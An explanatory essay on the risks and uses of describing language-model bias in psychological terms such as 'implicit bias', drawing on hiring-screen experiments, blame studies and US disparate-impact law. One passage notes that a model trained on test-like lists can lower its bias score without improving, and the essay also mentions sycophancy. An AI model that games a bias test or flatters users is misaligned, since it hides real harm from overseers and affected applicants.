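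Lin rejects the claim that a model "can act as only a single participant". The same model can write as a teenager, a pensioner, an expert or a layperson, depending on the prompt. This matters for bias research because we normally expect a person's attitude to women to affect much of what they do. GPT-4's gender score on the LLM Word Association Test was high in English but below 0.1 in French, and the gender bias in models' bedtime stories poorly predicted the bias in their user profiles. A company that approved a model for hiring because it produced balanced word lists would be assuming a consistency that researchers haven't found.

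Despite this variation, models do have stable tendencies of some kind, because Shao and colleagues' program could usually identify which of nine models had filled in a set of questionnaires. We can reasonably talk about GPT-4's tendencies if we specify the prompts.

Describing a bias as an attitude also suggests remedies we might use to change a person's attitude, such as appealing to their values, pointing out the bias or giving them more time to think. Similar methods have had mixed results with models. Reasoning sharply lowered Claude Opus 4.1's word-test score but hardly changed Gemini's. An instruction not to discriminate didn't stop models from favouring some groups in Karvonen and Marks's realistic hiring prompts. Editing the models' activations worked much better, but psychologists have no equivalent method for people.

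Ibrahim and Cheng warn that psychological terms can narrow the search for solutions. Researchers who call a model's excessive agreement with users "sycophancy", for example, may try to fix it with prompts about independence or self-assertion. One alternative they suggest is control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a system's output within set limits. A developer could apply this idea to a hiring tool without a theory of its attitudes toward women, by submitting the same applications under men's and women's names and withholding the tool if the recommendation rates differed by more than an agreed amount.

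Comparing models with people can also lead developers to dismiss a remedy too early. In Wu and colleagues' hiring game, making diversity an explicit goal was the most reliable way to reduce stratification. A developer who thought of a model as an aversive racist might assume that moral appeals were useless and leave a fairness instruction out of the prompt.

A third mistake is to interpret a lower score as a change in attitude. Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 0.05 on the word test, while the old one scored 0.60. If a person's attitudes had changed that much, we would expect them to treat women better at work and at home. But the developer may have trained the model on lists that closely resemble the test, or the new model may refuse to sort the words and the researchers may count a refusal as zero. Ibrahim and Cheng point out that models can quickly reach the top of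 a benchmark without a corresponding improvement in general ability. The same may be true of bias scores, since Kondapally and colleagues' dialect training did not reliably carry over from one rating format to another. Testing the model on decisions the developer had never seen would better show whether it had improved.

### Who gets the blame?

In September 2026, Freire, Nahon and colleagues reviewed the risks of describing AI systems in human terms in their paper *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They list 21 concerns in five groups: people's beliefs, emotions, independence and moral judgments, and the effects on institutions. One concern is that phrases like "the AI decided" draw attention away from the people who trained, bought, configured and used the system. A company might then avoid blame by presenting a failure as its AI's mistake.

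Freire and colleagues think that even "algorithmic bias" sometimes obscures the datasets and design choices that cause harm. That standard is hard to meet, since a two-word phrase can't list every cause. Much of their review rests on argument instead of experiments, and they often acknowledge that causal evidence is still missing. But they do cite an experiment by Petersen and Almor on harm caused by AI, in which describing the system as an agent or as an instrument influenced how people divided responsibility between the system and its creators.

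The word "implicit" may separately affect blame. *Consequences of Attributing Discrimination to Implicit vs. Explicit Bias* (Daumeyer, Onyeador and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies in which people read about discrimination attributed to either implicit or explicit attitudes. Participants held the perpetrators less accountable when the bias was implicit, and often thought them less deserving of punishment. In some circumstances, participants were also less concerned about the bias and less willing to support efforts to reduce it. Daumeyer, Onyeador and Richeson (2020) found the same effect on accountability for gender discrimination, among both men and women.

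These comparisons can't show whether "implicit" lowers blame or "explicit" raises it. *Presumed Unintentional* helps because its experiments included people who received no information about bias. Across three studies, White participants saw discrimination as less intentional when researchers described racial bias as implicit than when they described it as explicit or gave no information. So the word "implicit" seems to have an effect of its own.

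Blaming people less for unintended discrimination may be fair. Being less willing to prevent it is harder to justify, because an applicant who loses a job to implicit bias is no better off than one who loses it to open hostility.

People also react less strongly when a machine discriminates. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because its first-stage screener gave them lower ratings than men. For some participants the screener was a human resources specialist, and for others it was a self-learning algorithm. These are average answers from three of the eight studies, on scales from 0 to 100:

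| Judgment | Human screener | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The screener's motives were prejudiced | 74.7 | 59.4 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 73.4 | 61.1 |
| Outrage at the company | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| The company is liable for intentional discrimination | 66.6 | 49.1 |

The difference in outrage at the discrimination was not statistically significant among the first 240 participants, so Bigman and colleagues recruited about 560 more. Adding participants after seeing a nonsignificant result makes a false positive more likely. But the researchers registered the extension in advance, and five other experiments found the same effect.

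The results for the company are less clear. Before hearing about any discrimination, participants were more outraged at the company that used an algorithm than at the one with a human screener (23.6 against 11.4). Learning of the discrimination raised outrage less at the company with the algorithm, but the final levels did not differ significantly. Other participants compared two companies side by side and judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly. Using an algorithm therefore seems to protect a company's reputation only slightly, if at all, though it may help more when people are judging whether the company meant to discriminate.

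People's reactions also depended on what they knew about the developer. In another study, participants were more outraged by an algorithm from a company known for treating women badly (5.83 out of 7) than by one from a company known for treating them well (4.96). This supports naming the developer in a report about a biased model.

Bigman and colleagues don't claim that lower outrage at algorithms is irrational. Algorithms may be easier to correct than people, for instance. It is unclear how far their results apply to language models, because they described an invented résumé screener that didn't talk, and people may attribute more of a mind to a system that can explain its decisions in fluent English. The experiments on the word "implicit" concerned human perpetrators, so they don't show what happens when a writer applies the word to a machine.

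The label "implicit bias" could increase or reduce blame. It may make a model sound more like a person with prejudices than "error rate" does. It may also excuse the developer by suggesting that the bias was hard to find, although Bai and colleagues found it in GPT-4 with a prompt a few lines long. Researchers could test these effects by giving people the same story about a language model that rejects qualified women, with versions that call this implicit bias, call it bias, or only report the rejections. Participants would then say how responsible they thought the model, its developer and the employer were.

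Some claims under American employment law don't depend on anyone's attitude. Bigman and colleagues asked about intentional discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but the law also covers disparate impact, where an apparently neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. The Supreme Court recognized such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but the statute also allows private lawsuits. Suppose a screening tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women. If the women show that the tool caused this gap, the employer has to show that using it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The women don't have to prove that the tool, its developer or the employer is prejudiced. A score on the word test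 would be weak evidence in such a case, because it doesn't measure what happened to any applicants.

### What psychological terms have contributed

Researchers who borrowed concepts from psychology found biases that standard benchmarks had missed. Bai and colleagues tested GPT-4 further despite its good benchmark results because they knew that people who reject prejudice can still show bias on the Implicit Association Test. Hofmann and colleagues found dialect bias using the matched-guise technique. A researcher who saw models only as text predictors could have run the same tests, but might never have thought of them.

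This is a strong argument for using psychology as a source of experiments, but a weaker one for using its terms to explain the results. An analogy can lead to a real finding even if the mechanism in a model is completely different from the one in people.

Bai and colleagues also say they are not making claims about conscious or unconscious states. A defender could argue that this disclaimer is enough, since scientists often give ordinary words a narrower meaning. Critics partly agree. Lin sees no harm in saying that a computer "hates" us when it won't connect to a projector, because no one takes it literally. Freire and colleagues accept mental terms as shorthand if the writer makes their scope clear. But many people do take talk of a chatbot's beliefs literally, and a journalist can easily repeat "implicit bias" without the disclaimer.

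Flat technical wording, on the other hand, can make harm sound trivial. A reader of the phrase "uneven label assignment across demographic terms" may not realize that someone could lose a job. Bigman and colleagues have some evidence on this from a study in which they varied only the description of an algorithm. They described it either as "just like a human being", with tastes and opinions of its own, or as a tool that performed calculations. Participants who read the human-like description saw more prejudice in the algorithm (59.8 against 46.4 out of 100), but the two groups were almost equally outraged (51.8 and 52.1).

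Bigman and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. Seeing the algorithm as prejudiced increased outrage, while seeing it as human-like may have made people more forgiving. This is plausible, but they inferred the second effect from a statistical model and didn't test forgiveness directly. The tool-like wording did not make people care less, perhaps because both versions stated plainly that the company had hired almost no women. If so, a writer can avoid mental terms without trivializing the harm, as long as they say what happened to whom.

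### One finding in three wordings

In spring 2024, GPT-4 sorted lists of career and family words between "male" and "female", and its average score was 0.76 in the first of the four large runs. A journalist could report this result in at least three ways:

| Wording | Headline | What the writer has to show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental | GPT-4 hides a prejudice against working women | GPT-4 has a negative attitude to working women that affects its output across many tasks, and something conceals it | Even-handed treatment of women in other tasks, or no sign of a suppressed answer |
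| Behavioural | GPT-4 usually matches career words with men when it has to choose | The pattern appears repeatedly, including with other suitable words and instructions | The pattern disappears when researchers reword the task |
| Statistical | GPT-4 averages 0.76 on a career and gender word test | The researchers ran the test as described and calculated the score correctly | A mistake in the data or the calculation |

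A headline attributing hidden prejudice to the model goes well beyond the result. Matching "salary" with "male" fits a stereotype, but it does not express dislike of women who work. GPT-4 also nearly always approved women for the career workshop when it judged one person at a time. A writer could still defend the headline by arguing that judging people one at a time hides the prejudice, but that argument would need its own evidence.

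The behavioural headline is easier to check, and it includes the fact that GPT-4 had to choose. It leaves out the date and the model version. It also doesn't include the reason GPT-4 sorted the words this way, so it would be true whether the cause was an attitude, an association learned from text or a habit of sorting lists neatly.

The statistical headline is the safest but the least useful, because most readers would not know that the scale runs from −1 to 1, or that 0.76 means about 88% of the pairings followed the stereotype if each label got the same number of words. The number also looks more definite than it is, because scoring the same lists differently could change it. It belongs in the body of the article, where the writer has room to explain it.

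None of these headlines mentions anyone who was harmed, because the word test didn't involve real applicants. If an employer had used GPT-4 to screen applicants and an audit had found a gap between men and women, a better headline would be "Employer's AI screening tool rejected qualified women twice as often as qualified men". The writer would need the hiring records to support it, and readers would know to ask the employer for an explanation.
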